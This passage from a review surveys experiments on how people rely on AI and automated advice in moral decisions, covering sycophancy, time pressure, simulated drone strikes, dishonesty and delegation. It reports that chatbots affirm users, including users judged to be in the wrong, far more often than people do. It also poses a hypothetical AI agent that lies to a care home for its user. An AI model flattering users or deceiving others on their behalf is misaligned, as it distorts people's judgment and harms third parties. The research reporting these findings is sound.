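Sycophancy damages advice in a different way, by making the answer depend on who is asking. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, measured how often 11 models endorsed what users had done or planned to do. They report that the models did so 49% more often than people on average. This seems to mean percentage points, because on general requests for advice, people endorsed the user's action in 39% of cases and the models in roughly 87%.

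Cheng and colleagues also used 2,000 posts from r/AmITheAsshole in which the community had judged the writer to be in the wrong. The models sided with the writer in 51% of them. A third set contained 6,560 statements about harmful acts, such as deceiving an employer or forging a signature, and the models endorsed the act in 47% of the replies that took a position.

The figure for the Reddit posts limits how much a model's approval should raise someone's confidence that they were in the right. If the community's verdicts were correct and the models approved of every writer who was in the right, someone who was 60% sure of being in the right should become at most 75% sure after a typical model approves. If the models sometimes criticised people who were in the right, approval should raise confidence even less.

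Cheng and colleagues tested how such approval affects people in three experiments with 2,405 US participants. In two, participants imagined being a person whom Reddit users had blamed in a dispute, then read a reply that either affirmed or criticised that person's behaviour. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot over eight turns. The researchers had instructed the chatbot either to affirm participants or to disapprove of what they had done.

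| | Imagined disputes | Real conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in being in the right, on a scale from 1 to 7 | 2.04 and 1.53 points higher after affirmation | 1.04 points higher |
| Willingness to repair the relationship, on a scale from 1 to 7 | 1.45 and 1.03 points lower | 0.49 points lower |

Willingness to repair the relationship covered steps such as apologising or changing one's behaviour. Participants also wrote to the other person in the dispute, and 50% of those who had received affirmation apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of those who had received criticism. Participants rated a reply less favourably when it was labelled as AI-written, but, as in the experiments on distrust, it influenced them just as much.

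Affirming replies rarely mentioned the other person's point of view, which may partly explain the effect. Participants still rated these replies better, trusted the chatbot more and said they would be about 13% more likely to return to it with similar questions. The "dependence" in the paper's title refers to this stated intention. The researchers did not follow participants to see whether they came back or stopped asking other people.

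The experiments compared affirmation with criticism, and no group received neutral advice or no advice at all. The difference between the groups could therefore mean that affirmation made people more self-righteous, that criticism made them more contrite, or both. Cheng and colleagues explain that they had trouble creating a neutral condition because readers often took neutral replies as approval. Also, nobody established who was at fault in the real conflicts. If a participant had done nothing wrong, the critical chatbot gave bad advice, and an increased willingness to apologise may have been over-reliance on it.

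### More trust but no more influence

Maier and colleagues objected that Cheng and colleagues took their human answers overwhelmingly from Reddit, where people tend to be argumentative. Comparing chatbots with unusually critical people would make the chatbots look more sycophantic than they are.

The objection is strongest for the general advice questions. In their preprint, Cheng and colleagues (2025) describe the human answers as top-voted Reddit replies and advice from professional columnists. For the disputes in which the community had blamed the writer, they found similar results when they used crowdworkers' judgments instead of the community's. The objection doesn't affect their three experiments on users, which compared affirming replies with critical ones and needed no human baseline.

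Even with matched human advisors, Maier and colleagues found the large gap in affirmation mentioned earlier, 87% for the chatbot and 47% for people. Outright challenges were rare from both, at 0% and 3%. Some of the gap may reflect effort, because people who type a few short replies have fewer chances to affirm anything. Affirming a plan to give part of a prize to charity is also not obviously bad advice, whereas siding with someone who has mistreated a friend often is.

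Participants trusted the chatbot more than the human advisors (an average rating of 5.64 out of 7, compared with 4.35) and found its advice more convincing. In several earlier studies, people trusted human advisors more. The results may differ because participants here judged whole conversations with advisors who varied in effort. Only 64% of those with a human advisor believed they had talked to a person, but the trust gap was also present among those who did.

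Despite the extra trust, donations didn't reliably differ, although the result doesn't rule out a modest effect. The data are consistent with access to the chatbot having reduced donations by as much as £10 or raised them by about £1, compared with having no advisor. People who had talked with the chatbot were also not significantly more confident in their decision than those without advice.

High trust therefore doesn't show over-reliance. If an advisor almost never objects, its approval should have very little effect, and on average participants acted as if they understood this. They may also have had firm preferences about money that no advisor was likely to change. These results differ less from Cheng and colleagues' than they appear to, because their critical chatbot pushed people away from their own view, while neither kind of advisor in the donation experiment pushed people away from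 theirs very much.

Donations were also similar because the chatbot and the human advisors suggested similar amounts, averaging £36.70 and £35.90 when they named a figure. Yet when Maier and colleagues put the donation question to the same model directly, it gave the entire £97 to charity in all 20 attempts. The model's recommendation changed once a user with their own preferences joined the conversation, so researchers who test a model in isolation can misjudge the advice people receive.

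## Time pressure and limited mental resources

A common prediction is that people rely more on AI when they have little time or are mentally overloaded. If this is true of moral advice, experiments in which people answer at their own pace understate how much a chatbot would sway someone like the son in the care-home case, who is tired and has to decide by tomorrow.

### Why hurry might increase reliance

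The simplest reason to expect people to defer more to AI moral advice under time pressure is that checking advice takes time. Someone with a few seconds to decide may be able to read a recommendation but not compare it with the facts of the case. People may also defer to save effort. Psychologists call the use of external tools to reduce mental load "cognitive offloading". A person might offload by writing a reminder or by letting a chatbot weigh the considerations for and against a care home. People may do this even without a deadline, for example when they are tired.

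An AI's recommendation could also sway people before they have weighed any evidence. *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Buçinca and colleagues, 2024) explains this by anchoring, the tendency for the first piece of information people receive to influence them too much. People move away from this anchor as they think, so if they run out of time, they end up closer to it. An AI's answer can serve as the anchor when it comes first.

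But if people form a view before they hear the advice, as in a judge–advisor experiment, their own answer is the anchor, so anchoring implies that time pressure should make them stick to it.

Mathematical models of decision-making can distinguish a bias towards one answer from general carelessness. In an evidence accumulation model, each option gains support as a person takes in evidence, and the person chooses whichever option reaches a threshold first. A low threshold produces fast, careless decisions, while a head start for one option means the person favoured it before looking at the evidence.

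In *Modeling the cognitive processes of accepting clinical decision support*, Van Maanen, Bachmann and colleagues (2025) fitted such a model to the decisions of 46 people judging whether X-rays showed a fracture. Participants believed that the advice came from an AI or from other participants. They agreed with both sources about equally often but took 90 milliseconds longer over the AI's advice. According to the model, they set a higher threshold for the AI's advice, but the recommended answer had no bigger head start with one source than with the other. The main results were the same in a second experiment, where the human advice supposedly came from expert radiologists.

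The AI label therefore seems to have made people slightly more cautious. However, the comparison cannot rule out that AI and human advice both produced the same head start. The researchers also prompted everyone to answer quickly, so they could not test whether time pressure makes a head start more likely.

Time pressure might even weaken the influence of advice if people need time to take in the reasons for it. Venerina, Koch and colleagues (2026), in *A phenomenon of AI-conformity*, tested 165 people on moral dilemmas. Some participants heard what they believed was an AI's answer before giving their own, and in most of the dilemmas this answer went against common moral opinion. These participants conformed 0.8 standard deviations more when the AI justified its answer in one or two sentences than when it gave only the answer. In the footbridge and laptop experiments, though, reasons added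 little. If brief reasons sometimes matter, people too rushed to follow them should be harder to sway, but Venerina and colleagues did not vary the time available.

If people rely more on advice when hurried, they may be right to do so, because hurry can make their own judgment worse. In the earlier example, the son's confidence should fall from 70% to 37% when an advisor who is right 80% of the time disagrees with him. If haste means he should start with only 60% confidence, it should fall to 27%. Evidence of over-reliance has to show that hurried people follow advice they could have recognised as bad.

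### Hurried decisions with right answers

Most research on time pressure and automated advice uses practical tasks with known right answers. In a luggage-screening experiment by Rieger and Manzey (2022), participants had either 9 or 4.5 seconds to inspect each X-ray. *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction* (Salatino, Prével et al., 2025) reports that time pressure in this experiment affected performance with and without automated advice, and that participants agreed with many incorrect recommendations. But *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling et al., 2026) cites the same experiment as showing that people relied less on automation when time was short. Both descriptions could be accurate if participants followed many wrong recommendations under both time limits, but fewer under the shorter one.

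Tatasciore and Loft (2024), also summarised by Salatino and colleagues, got a result closer to the prediction. Participants accepted or rejected automated advice about which unmanned vehicle to send on a mission, and they detected fewer of the automation's errors when they had 12 seconds to decide than when they had 25.

Swaroop and colleagues tested whether it matters when people see an AI's recommendation. Participants solved logic puzzles about which medicine to give to sick aliens. Some saw the recommendation along with the puzzle, while others saw it only after giving a first answer. In an experiment with 316 people, the researchers randomly assigned participants to work with or without on-screen timers. As the anchoring explanation predicts, people with timers who saw the recommendation at once over-relied on it more than those who answered first, and there was no such difference among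 people without timers.

The team's first experiment, in which each of 159 participants made decisions both with and without a timer, gave mixed results. People who had started with a timer behaved much the same way after it was removed. Comparing the same person's hurried and unhurried decisions can therefore hide an effect of time pressure, which matters for the moral experiments below.

The effect of time pressure also depends on when it begins. Swaroop and colleagues describe research by Cao and colleagues (2023) in which time pressure sometimes increased and sometimes decreased reliance on AI, depending on the task and on when in the decision the pressure began. *From 911 to Hospital* (2026), a paper about AI in emergency medical services, reports from earlier studies that people rely more on AI if they have little time to look at the case before it makes a suggestion, and follow it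 less blindly if they have enough time afterwards. *How Performance Pressure Influences* (2024) reports that pressure improved people's use of AI advice with some types of explanation and worsened it with others.

Time pressure can also affect experts. Rosbach and colleagues asked 28 pathology professionals, most with more than 15 years' experience, to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. Two weeks later, they repeated the task with an AI's estimates on the screen. In each round, they had a 10-second countdown for half of the images. The average weight of advice, measured with a variant that always lies between 0 and 1, rose from 0.48 without the countdown to 0.54 with it, a small but statistically significant increase.

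The experts seem to have benefited from the AI's help. When they worked alone, the countdown raised their average error from 13.6 to 15.3 percentage points. When they had the AI's help, their average error was 11.7 points without the countdown and 12.2 with it. Their own estimates were less accurate when hurried, so they had good reason to give those estimates less weight.

Rosbach and colleagues also counted how often the AI led an expert from a right answer to a wrong one, treating an estimate as right if it fell on the correct side of a 25% threshold used in genetic testing. This happened in 19 of 280 cases with the countdown and 19 of 280 without it, or about 7% in each condition. In these cases, the estimates were off by 27.8 points under time pressure and 19.4 points without it. But there were only 38 such cases in total, so the study could have missed a true increase of about four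 percentage points in the rate of wrong switches.

In all these tasks, the advice appeared on the screen without people asking for it. Consulting a chatbot takes time, which could discourage people in a hurry from doing it. Shaw and Nave, in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave 485 people reasoning puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer, and a chat assistant they could consult. The assistant answered some puzzles correctly and gave confident wrong answers to others. About half of the participants had 30 seconds per puzzle, and the rest had no time limit.

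| | No time limit | 30 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Solved a puzzle correctly without access to AI | 46.9% | 32.6% |
| Consulted the AI when it was available | 53.9% | 49.9% |
| Followed its advice when it was right | 80.3% | 67.4% |
| Followed its advice when it was wrong | 74.6% | 72.3% |

People under time pressure did much worse on their own, but they did not consult the AI more or follow its wrong answers more often. The largest change in their use of advice was that they followed correct answers less often. Some may have run out of time after opening the chat. Time pressure may also have made people worse at telling good advice from bad, but the evidence for this was not statistically significant (p = 0.10). Even without a time limit, people followed wrong advice about three quarters of the time, so there was limited room for that rate to rise.

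### Drone operators with four seconds to decide

Salatino and colleagues tested how time pressure affects moral decisions with 36 cadets and officers from the Royal Military Academy in Brussels. Participants played drone operators who had to decide whether to attack a group of enemies. In the clear cases, either an attack put no civilians or infrastructure at risk or there was no good reason to attack. In the moral cases, an attack would bring a military advantage but could harm civilians or infrastructure, while holding fire could endanger allied troops.

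Participants had 15 seconds per decision in some blocks of the experiment and 4 seconds in others. They worked with and without an AI, whose recommendation appeared after they reviewed the scenario but before they decided. After seeing the outcome of each decision, they rated how responsible they felt for it on a scale from −100 to 100.

Participants attacked in 95.8% of the cases that clearly called for an attack, 1.8% of those that clearly did not and 60.3% of the moral cases. Salatino and colleagues analysed only these overall rates, not how often decisions matched the AI's advice, so the results cannot show whether participants over-relied on the AI. If participants would attack in 60% of moral cases without advice, and the AI recommended attacking in half of them, its advice could raise the rate to 80% in that half and lower it to 40% in the other. The overall rate would still be 60%,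 although the AI had changed one decision in five.

The ratings of responsibility did change:

| | Average felt responsibility |
|---|---|
| Without AI | 75.2 |
| With AI | 69.1 |
| 15 seconds to decide | 73.3 |
| 4 seconds to decide | 70.8 |

In the moral cases alone, the shorter limit lowered the average from 73.8 to 70.3. These are small differences on a 200-point scale, and participants still felt largely responsible in every condition. The ratings don't show whether participants were in fact less responsible.

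Salatino and colleagues take the lower ratings under time pressure as evidence that hurry may lead to over-reliance on AI. However, the ratings combine decisions made with and without AI, and someone with only four seconds may feel less responsible because of the deadline, however much they rely on the advice. The deadline may also have changed which decisions entered the data, because the next case began automatically if a participant did not answer in time. If hurried participants failed to answer the hardest cases, the four-second results come disproportionately from easier ones.

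The follow-up experiment, *Split-Second Decisions*, tested over-reliance directly by making some of the AI's recommendations obviously wrong. Cadets and officers were more likely to take the wrongly recommended action when they had AI assistance, but time pressure did not increase this effect or significantly change their moral decisions overall. Participants again felt less responsible when they worked with the AI, especially under high time pressure, though they appeared to readjust their sense of responsibility when the AI's recommendation was wrong.

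This is the most direct test of the prediction among the experiments on moral decisions, and its result goes against the prediction. But hurry should have the least effect on whether people catch obvious errors, since a person may need only a second or two to see that an attack would kill civilians for no military gain. It should matter more when the mistake takes effort to find, for example when a sensible-sounding recommendation depends on a wrong estimate of how many civilians are nearby.

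A small experiment could also miss a real effect. An experiment with 36 participants, like the 2025 one, would have about an 80% chance of detecting an average change half as large as the standard deviation of people's individual changes. For example, if hurry made some people follow wrong advice more often and others less often, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, the experiment would usually detect an average increase of 10 points but usually miss one of 5. A null result would therefore not rule out a smaller effect that still mattered in decisions about life and death.

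How the researchers chose the moral scenarios also affects what counts as bad advice. According to the supplement to *Split-Second Decisions*, five officers assessed 128 situations and rated 55 as morally demanding. Five other officers then said whether they would attack in each of the 55, and the researchers kept 15 in which at least one would. This second group chose to attack 20% of the time. If that figure refers to the 15 selected situations, exactly one officer in five chose to attack in each, so the officers largely agreed on holding fire.

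The 2025 experiment also had 15 moral scenarios. If they were the same ones, its participants attacked about three times as often as the expert officers. Experts can make moral mistakes, but their answers would let researchers test whether AI advice leads hurried people to depart from expert opinion even when the advice is not obviously wrong.

### Doubt and mental ability without a deadline

Tamura and colleagues set no time limit, but their trolley study is relevant to limited mental resources because participants also took a standard intelligence test. The researchers estimated how each characteristic was related to the odds of changing sides after ChatGPT's counterargument, holding the others constant. In the table, 1 means no difference in those odds, numbers above 1 mean higher odds, and asterisks mark statistically significant results.

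| Characteristic | Switch case | Footbridge case |
|---|---|---|
| Belonging to the older group (65–83) instead of the younger (19–28) | 4.62* | 1.23 |
| One point more confidence in the first answer, on a five-point scale | 0.57* | 0.74 |
| One point more felt difficulty, on a five-point scale | 1.44* | 1.41* |
| One IQ point more | 0.99 | 0.94* |
| One point more trust in the social benefit of AI, on a scale from 5 to 35 | 1.07 | 0.99 |

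Part of the link between doubt and reversal may come from how the researchers counted reversals. If confident people gave more extreme ratings, those ratings had to move further to count as reversals.

Trust in AI did not predict reversal in either case, which fits the weak link between trust and influence in other studies. But the estimate for the switch case is imprecise enough to be compatible with a one-standard-deviation increase in trust (about four points) doubling the odds of reversal.

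In the footbridge case, scoring 15 IQ points higher corresponded to about 60% lower odds of changing sides. Older adults who changed sides in this case had lower average scores on all ten parts of the intelligence test than those who did not, and the difference was statistically significant for nine. This pattern did not appear among younger adults or in the switch case.

Tamura and colleagues suggest that older adults with lower scores may have used the counterargument to save mental effort. The test results fit this explanation only loosely. Two of the largest differences were in tests of reasoning, and the only part without a significant difference measured processing speed. People who reason well may instead have been better at finding a reply to ChatGPT's argument. They may also give more consistent answers when asked the same question twice, with or without advice.

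Because every participant received a counterargument, the study cannot separate this inconsistency from persuasion. No group received the same argument from a person, so the study also cannot show that people with lower scores are especially open to arguments from AI.

Age is also hard to interpret. Older adults reversed more often than younger ones in both the switch case (39% versus 23%) and the footbridge case (41% versus 32%), but the overall difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.08). The researchers calculate that they could reliably detect only an odds ratio of about 3.45 or more, equivalent to a difference of 50% versus 78%. Only 12% of the older adults had used a language model before, compared with 84% of the younger ones, so unfamiliarity with the technology could explain some of the gap. Older adults were also more confident in their first answers, so greater doubt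 cannot explain why they changed sides more often.

### Where the prediction holds up

Time pressure seems to increase over-reliance on AI when the recommendation appears before people have formed a view, and it can make them miss errors they would otherwise catch. Evidence from practical tasks supports these two claims better than the general claim that hurried people rely more on AI, which is too broad. Neither the reasoning puzzles nor the drone follow-up showed that people follow bad advice more when time is short, and the pathologists' greater reliance was at least partly sensible.

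Neither version has had a good test with moral advice. In the 2025 drone experiment, participants reviewed each scenario before they saw the recommendation, and the follow-up used errors that were easy to spot. A better test would randomly assign people to a short or long time limit, show the advice either before or after they form a view, and include recommendations that sound reasonable but rest on a factual error. If the order matters, asking for the user's own view first could be a useful safeguard.

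The claim about mental overload has less evidence. Doubt and lower test scores predicted reversals in the trolley study, but these are lasting or pre-existing differences between people. They don't show what happens when the same person is tired or distracted. Researchers could test this by giving some participants a second task, such as remembering a string of numbers, while they consider the advice.

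This gap matters because most people who ask a chatbot for moral advice have more than a few seconds. The son has until tomorrow, which is long enough to read the reply carefully, check what it says about the care home and phone his sister. If he accepts the recommendation without doing any of this, he is more likely to be too tired or worried to keep thinking about it than to be short of time.

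## Grave stakes, uncertainty and self-interest

Besides tiredness and a deadline, the son in the care-home case faces grave stakes, uncertainty and the temptation to keep his salary. The grave stakes might make him check a chatbot's advice more carefully, or make him more eager to let someone else decide. His uncertainty is a reason to listen to advice, but the temptation also gives him a reason to favour whatever advice lets him keep his salary.

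### Deciding whether to kill

Two teams have tested AI advice in simulated decisions to kill, and they got opposite results. Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, asked people to play the operator of an armed drone. To make the task feel serious, they showed participants pictures of civilians, including children, and of the devastation after a drone strike. Participants then visited 12 destinations and followed the same steps at each:

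1. Eight aerial photographs appear for 0.65 seconds each, four with a symbol for enemies and four with a symbol for civilians.
2. One photograph reappears without its symbol. The participant says whether it showed enemies or civilians, and how confident they are.
3. A robot gives its own answer, and the participant answers again.
4. The participant fires a missile or withdraws.

The robot introduced itself as a machine programmed to process such images, but warned that it could be wrong. It could not actually process images. It agreed with half of the participants' answers and disagreed with the other half, whether or not the answers were correct. Participants never found out who had been right.

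In the first experiment, 135 students reversed their answers in 58.3% of cases where the robot disagreed. Their first answers were correct 72.1% of the time, but accuracy fell to 53.8% when the robot disagreed. A life-sized robot in the room was not detectably more influential than the same robot on a screen.

Participants still had some sense of when they were wrong. In 100 disagreements with the robot, about 72 first answers would have been correct and 28 wrong, if people were as accurate in these cases as in the rest. If they had reversed 58.3% of each kind, they would have kept about 30 correct answers and corrected about 16 wrong ones, for an accuracy of 46%. Their actual accuracy was 53.8%, which implies that they gave up about 53% of their correct answers and 72% of their wrong ones. Even so, the robot led them to abandon about 38 correct answers for every 20 mistakes they corrected.

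Confidence probably helped them tell the difference. Participants who kept their answer despite the robot's objection had an average initial confidence of 66 on a scale from 0 to 100, while those who switched averaged 49. Switching did not make them more confident, which suggests that many gave way without being convinced.

A second experiment, with 423 US adults online, gave a similar result. Participants reversed 67.3% of their answers when the robot disagreed, and their accuracy fell from 65.0% to 41.3%. They were again less likely to reverse correct answers than wrong ones. The robot's appearance hardly mattered, since people reversed 67.9% of their answers when an animated humanoid disagreed and 65.1% when a plain machine disagreed in a text box.

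The robot's agreement raised people's confidence by about 16 points in both experiments, even though it was as uninformative as the robot's disagreement.

Holbrook and colleagues call the result overtrust. The damage to accuracy is clear, but participants had little chance to discover that the robot was guessing, because their only clue was how often it disagreed with them. If their errors were independent, a robot that was right 90% of the time would disagree with a typical participant in about four cases out of 12, and there would be about a 17% chance of six or more disagreements. The six disagreements that participants saw were therefore weak evidence that the robot was unreliable.

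Participants also seem to have overrated the robot relative to themselves. In the second experiment, they rated its ability at the task at 3.78 out of 5 and their own at 2.85, although they were right 65% of the time and the robot's answers were random. People who rated the robot as more intelligent reversed their answers more often. So trust predicted influence in this case, unlike in most of the studies of persuasion, perhaps because the robot gave no reasons for people to judge.

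Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues found no such influence in *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, a study of 81 trainee officers at the Australian Defence Force Academy. The cadets played gunners protecting soldiers on a reconnaissance mission. Each watched 12 video clips of about 20 seconds and could click a mouse to shoot. In one set of clips, a person came out of a cabin with a rifle or a camera. In the other, a person carrying a gun or a phone walked past one of the soldiers. The rules allowed cadets to shoot only after positively identifying hostile intent, so the researchers counted shooting armed people and sparing the others as correct.

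Some clips carried labels that imitated the output of vision AI, software that draws boxes around objects in a video and names them. The researchers made equal numbers of clips with correct labels, incorrect labels and no labels, and told the cadets beforehand that the labels could be wrong. The labels made no statistically significant difference to how often cadets decided correctly.

After the first 54 cadets showed no effect, the researchers suspected that the footage had been too clear for labels to matter. They showed darker, blurred versions to 27 new cadets. Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, report the following rates of correct decisions, which appear to cover both sets of clips:

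| Footage | Correct labels | No labels | Incorrect labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 78.6% | 78.2% | 75.9% |
| Blurred | 69.4% | 66.7% | 72.2% |

These figures don't rule out a modest effect. Assuming the decisions are independent, the 95% confidence interval for the advantage of correct labels over incorrect ones runs from about −5 to 11 percentage points in the clear footage and from −15 to 9 in the blurred footage. The second interval is wider because only 27 cadets saw the blurred clips, where help should have mattered most.

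Most of the mistakes came from the cabin clips, where the camera had an unusual shape. For clear footage of a person in military clothing, the researchers' statistical model estimates a 94% chance of a correct decision when the person held a rifle and a 32% chance when the person held the camera. A mistake in the camera clips meant shooting someone unarmed, so this pattern suggests that cadets were too ready to shoot, whereas Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues suggest that they hesitated. A correct label could have saved a life in these clips, but the published models do not test whether labels helped more in them than in other clips.

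### Why one group followed the advice and the other did not

The two teams used different measures, but their results can be put on the same scale by comparing accuracy when the advice happened to be right with accuracy when it was wrong. The figures from Holbrook and colleagues' first experiment imply a gap of about 57 percentage points. In the Australian experiments, the gap was about 3 points in the expected direction with clear footage and 3 in the opposite direction with blurred footage. Chance alone cannot explain such a large difference between the studies, which also differed in several other ways:

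| | Random robot | Labels on video |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | A symbol that had disappeared from view | A person still in view |
| Confidence | About 55 out of 100 before the advice | High, even after wrong decisions |
| Warning | The robot said it could be wrong | The researchers said the labels could be wrong |
| Form of advice | A direct answer to the participant's question | The name of an object |
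| Accuracy with right and wrong advice | About 91% and 34% | 79% and 76% in clear footage, 69% and 72% in blurred |

Dobos and colleagues suggest that their warning may have led cadets to ignore the labels. A warning cannot be the whole explanation, because the robot gave one too. The cadets could also see when a label was wrong, whereas the robot's mistakes were invisible. Many cadets reported that they stopped trusting the labels after noticing one mistake.

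Ignoring the labels was also sensible, because they were wrong as often as they were right and following them would not have helped overall. The cadets may have worked this out from the footage. If so, their behaviour would reflect good judgment about this system rather than a general resistance to AI.

The blurred footage partly tested whether people rely on advice more when the evidence is hard to see. Cadets who watched it said more often that the labels had affected them, but they decided no better with correct labels than with incorrect ones. They made more mistakes than the cadets who saw clear footage, but were more confident that they had decided correctly. If people follow advice because they feel unsure, as the robot experiments suggest, the blur did not create the uncertainty that would lead them to follow it.

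The form of the advice may matter too. The robot waited for the participant's answer, then contradicted it. If the participant stuck to the answer, the robot objected again before the decision to fire. A label only names an object, so the viewer still has to judge whether its owner is hostile. Military training alone probably doesn't explain the difference, because wrong recommendations about whether to attack swayed cadets and officers in the follow-up to the Belgian drone experiment. Researchers would have to change one feature at a time to separate these explanations, for instance by letting the robot's partners look at the marked photograph again.

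Both experiments are more about identifying threats in a moral setting than about advice on values. Participants had to decide who was a civilian, not whether killing civilians was wrong. The results are therefore more relevant to the son's factual questions, such as how often residents fall in a particular care home, than to whether he owes it to his father to give up work.

Neither team compared grave stakes with minor ones, so their experiments cannot show whether people rely on AI more or less because lives are at risk. The robot experiments contain one hint that the possible consequences affected reliance. Participants who had first identified civilians were less willing to change their answer, and so to kill, than those who had first identified enemies were to change theirs and not kill. Similarly, in Wolff's sacrificial dilemmas, opposing advice shifted utilitarian choices more than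 deontological ones.

### Advice to lie for money

Temptation differs from uncertainty because the person may know what is right. Leib, Köbis and colleagues (2023) studied temptation in *Corrupted by Algorithms?* using a die. Participants rolled it in private and reported the number, knowing it was worth £0.50 per point, up to £3 for a six. The researchers paid out on one report in ten. They could not tell whether any particular person had lied, but honest reports would average 3.5.

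Before rolling, most of the 1,817 participants read a short piece of advice that encouraged either honesty or lying. The researchers paid people to write some of the texts and generated the others with GPT-J, an early open language model they had trained on the human-written texts. Some participants knew whether a person or an AI had written their advice. Others knew only that the two were equally likely. Another group read no advice.

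| Advice | Average report |
|---|---|
| None | 3.98 |
| For honesty, by AI, author undisclosed | 4.00 |
| For honesty, by a person, author undisclosed | 3.92 |
| For lying, by AI, author undisclosed | 4.59 |
| For lying, by a person, author undisclosed | 4.58 |
| For lying, by AI, author disclosed | 4.61 |

Advice to lie made people more dishonest, but advice to be honest had no detectable effect. AI and human advice had about the same influence, and telling people that an AI had written the advice did not reduce its effect. Participants who were not told who wrote the advice guessed correctly 49.9% of the time, no better than chance.

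This asymmetry does not establish that people accept only advice that pays, because honesty advice had less room to change reports. Without advice, reports were only 0.48 above the honest average, so honesty advice could lower them by no more than that before they became honest on average, while advice to lie could raise them by as much as 2.02. The estimate for honesty advice is also too imprecise to rule out that it removed more than half of the overstatement. Wolff found a similar pattern in imaginary conflicts between altruism and self-interest, where selfish recommendations changed more decisions than altruistic ones.

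Advice to lie probably worked by giving participants permission. It could hardly have taught them anything about their interests, since they already knew that a six paid the most. Among participants who knew who had written their advice, those advised to lie rated overreporting as more justifiable than those advised to be honest did (41 against 28 on a scale from 0 to 100), and also as more common. But participants gave these ratings after the die roll, so some may have been defending what they had just done.

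Leib and colleagues argue that advice helps people break a rule for profit while still seeing themselves as moral. In that case, the quality of the advice matters less than having received it. The son might already know what he will do about the care home and ask a chatbot so that he can say he asked. Such an excuse is more useful if it also persuades other people, and *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (2025) examines whether advice reduces punishment.

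### Verdicts that fit existing beliefs

People can also accept advice selectively, when it confirms what they already think. Liu and Moore (2025), in *Intuitive judgements towards artificial intelligence verdicts of moral transgressions*, tested this in three experiments with 804 people. Participants read about an AI that had found an anomaly in someone's decisions. In one story, a loan manager had rejected unusually many mortgage applications from same-sex couples. In another, a judge had ruled unusually often in favour of claims against companies over environmental damage. The first finding was more likely to worry liberals, and the second was more likely to worry conservatives.

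In the first two experiments, participants said whether the person deserved an investigation based on the AI's finding. The more conservative they were, the less willing they were to investigate behaviour that would offend liberals. In the first experiment, participants who were one standard deviation more conservative were about 0.16 standard deviations less willing to investigate such behaviour, and about 0.15 more willing to investigate behaviour that would offend conservatives. In the third experiment, the researchers asked about suspending the person during an investigation and measured participants' views on gay rights and the environment directly. Participants were again readier to act when the AI's verdict agreed with those views.

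This alignment effect remained after Liu and Moore took general attitudes towards AI into account. Those attitudes predicted how far people trusted the AI in two of the three experiments, but did not reliably predict in any of them whether people would act on its verdict. Attitudes towards AI were also a poor guide to what people did with its advice in the persuasion studies.

The researchers acknowledge that accepting a verdict that fits one's views is not necessarily biased. Suppose an anomaly like the loan manager's is four times as likely if the manager is prejudiced as if not. Someone who starts out 50% sure of prejudice should become 80% sure, while someone who starts at 10% should reach only 31%. Both have given the AI's finding the same weight and still disagree about whether to act.

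To detect self-serving reasoning, researchers would need to show that people weigh equally strong evidence differently depending on whether they like its conclusion. They could ask participants to estimate prejudice before and after seeing the AI's verdict. The experiments were also limited because participants judged imaginary people, had nothing to gain, and mostly leaned left. No group received the same verdict from a human, so the effect may not be specific to AI.

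### Handing over the decision

A person who takes advice still has to act, whereas a person who delegates leaves the action to the AI. The son could ask a chatbot whether it would be wrong to put his father in a care home, or he could tell an AI agent to arrange his father's care and keep the cost down. If the agent then tells the home that his father is healthier than he is, the son has not told the lie himself and may never learn of it.

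*Trusting machines with morality* (Hüholt and Szech, 2026), a study from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, examines who delegates a moral choice. Participants could let a $5 donation buy a mosquito net for one child, or switch to a $7 donation that would provide vitamin A for seven children. They could also leave the choice to a delegate and never learn the outcome. Some were offered an AI as the delegate, and others were offered another participant. In a first study with 800 people, 17% of those offered the AI delegated, compared with 6.75% of those offered a human. In larger German and US samples, 27.8% delegated to the AI and 18.3% to the human.

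The larger study also varied the stakes. The choice was hypothetical for half the participants, while the others knew that the researchers would carry out one decision in ten.

| | Hypothetical choice | Real choice |
|---|---|---|
| Delegated to the AI | 25.9% | 29.7% |
| Delegated to a human | 20.7% | 15.9% |
| Rating of AI's moral ability, when the AI was the delegate | 2.63 out of 5 | 2.81 out of 5 |
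| Rating of AI's moral ability, when a human was the delegate | 2.47 out of 5 | 2.47 out of 5 |

People thus rated AI as better at such decisions when they could delegate one to it, and more so when the choice was real. Hüholt and Szech interpret this as self-serving belief. Nobody could keep the donation money, but delegating spared people a hard choice, and a higher opinion of the AI would help them justify delegating. When participants in the first study explained why they had delegated, 44% of those who chose the AI wrote that it would make a better decision, compared with 4% of those who chose a human. Those who chose a human more often admitted wanting to hand over responsibility (44% against 19%).

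The evidence for self-deception is suggestive but weak. The increase from 2.63 to 2.81 is small, and all the average ratings were below the midpoint of the scale. People may also think harder about what an AI can do when it might actually make the decision. It was not absurd to expect an AI to compare two charities better than a randomly chosen stranger, since the comparison depended partly on how many children each donation would protect.

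Delegation was more clearly related to the difficulty of the choice than to the stakes. In the larger study, 16.8% of people who found the choice very easy delegated it, compared with 41.0% of those who found it very difficult. This is only a correlation, but it resembles the pattern in the robot experiments, where people who felt unsure gave way more often. Framing the choice as which donation to destroy, instead of which to make, did not significantly change how many people delegated.

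Delegation also appeals to people when money is at stake because it lets them ask for a dishonest result without spelling it out. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, tested this with another die-rolling task. Participants saw ten rolls and earned one US cent for each point reported. Some reported the numbers themselves, and others instructed a machine to do it. Köbis and colleagues recorded the rolls, so they could tell who had been honest.

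| Method of reporting | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Reporting the numbers themselves | About 95% |
| Telling the machine what to report for each roll | About 75% |
| Choosing example data to train the machine | About 50% |
| Setting a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

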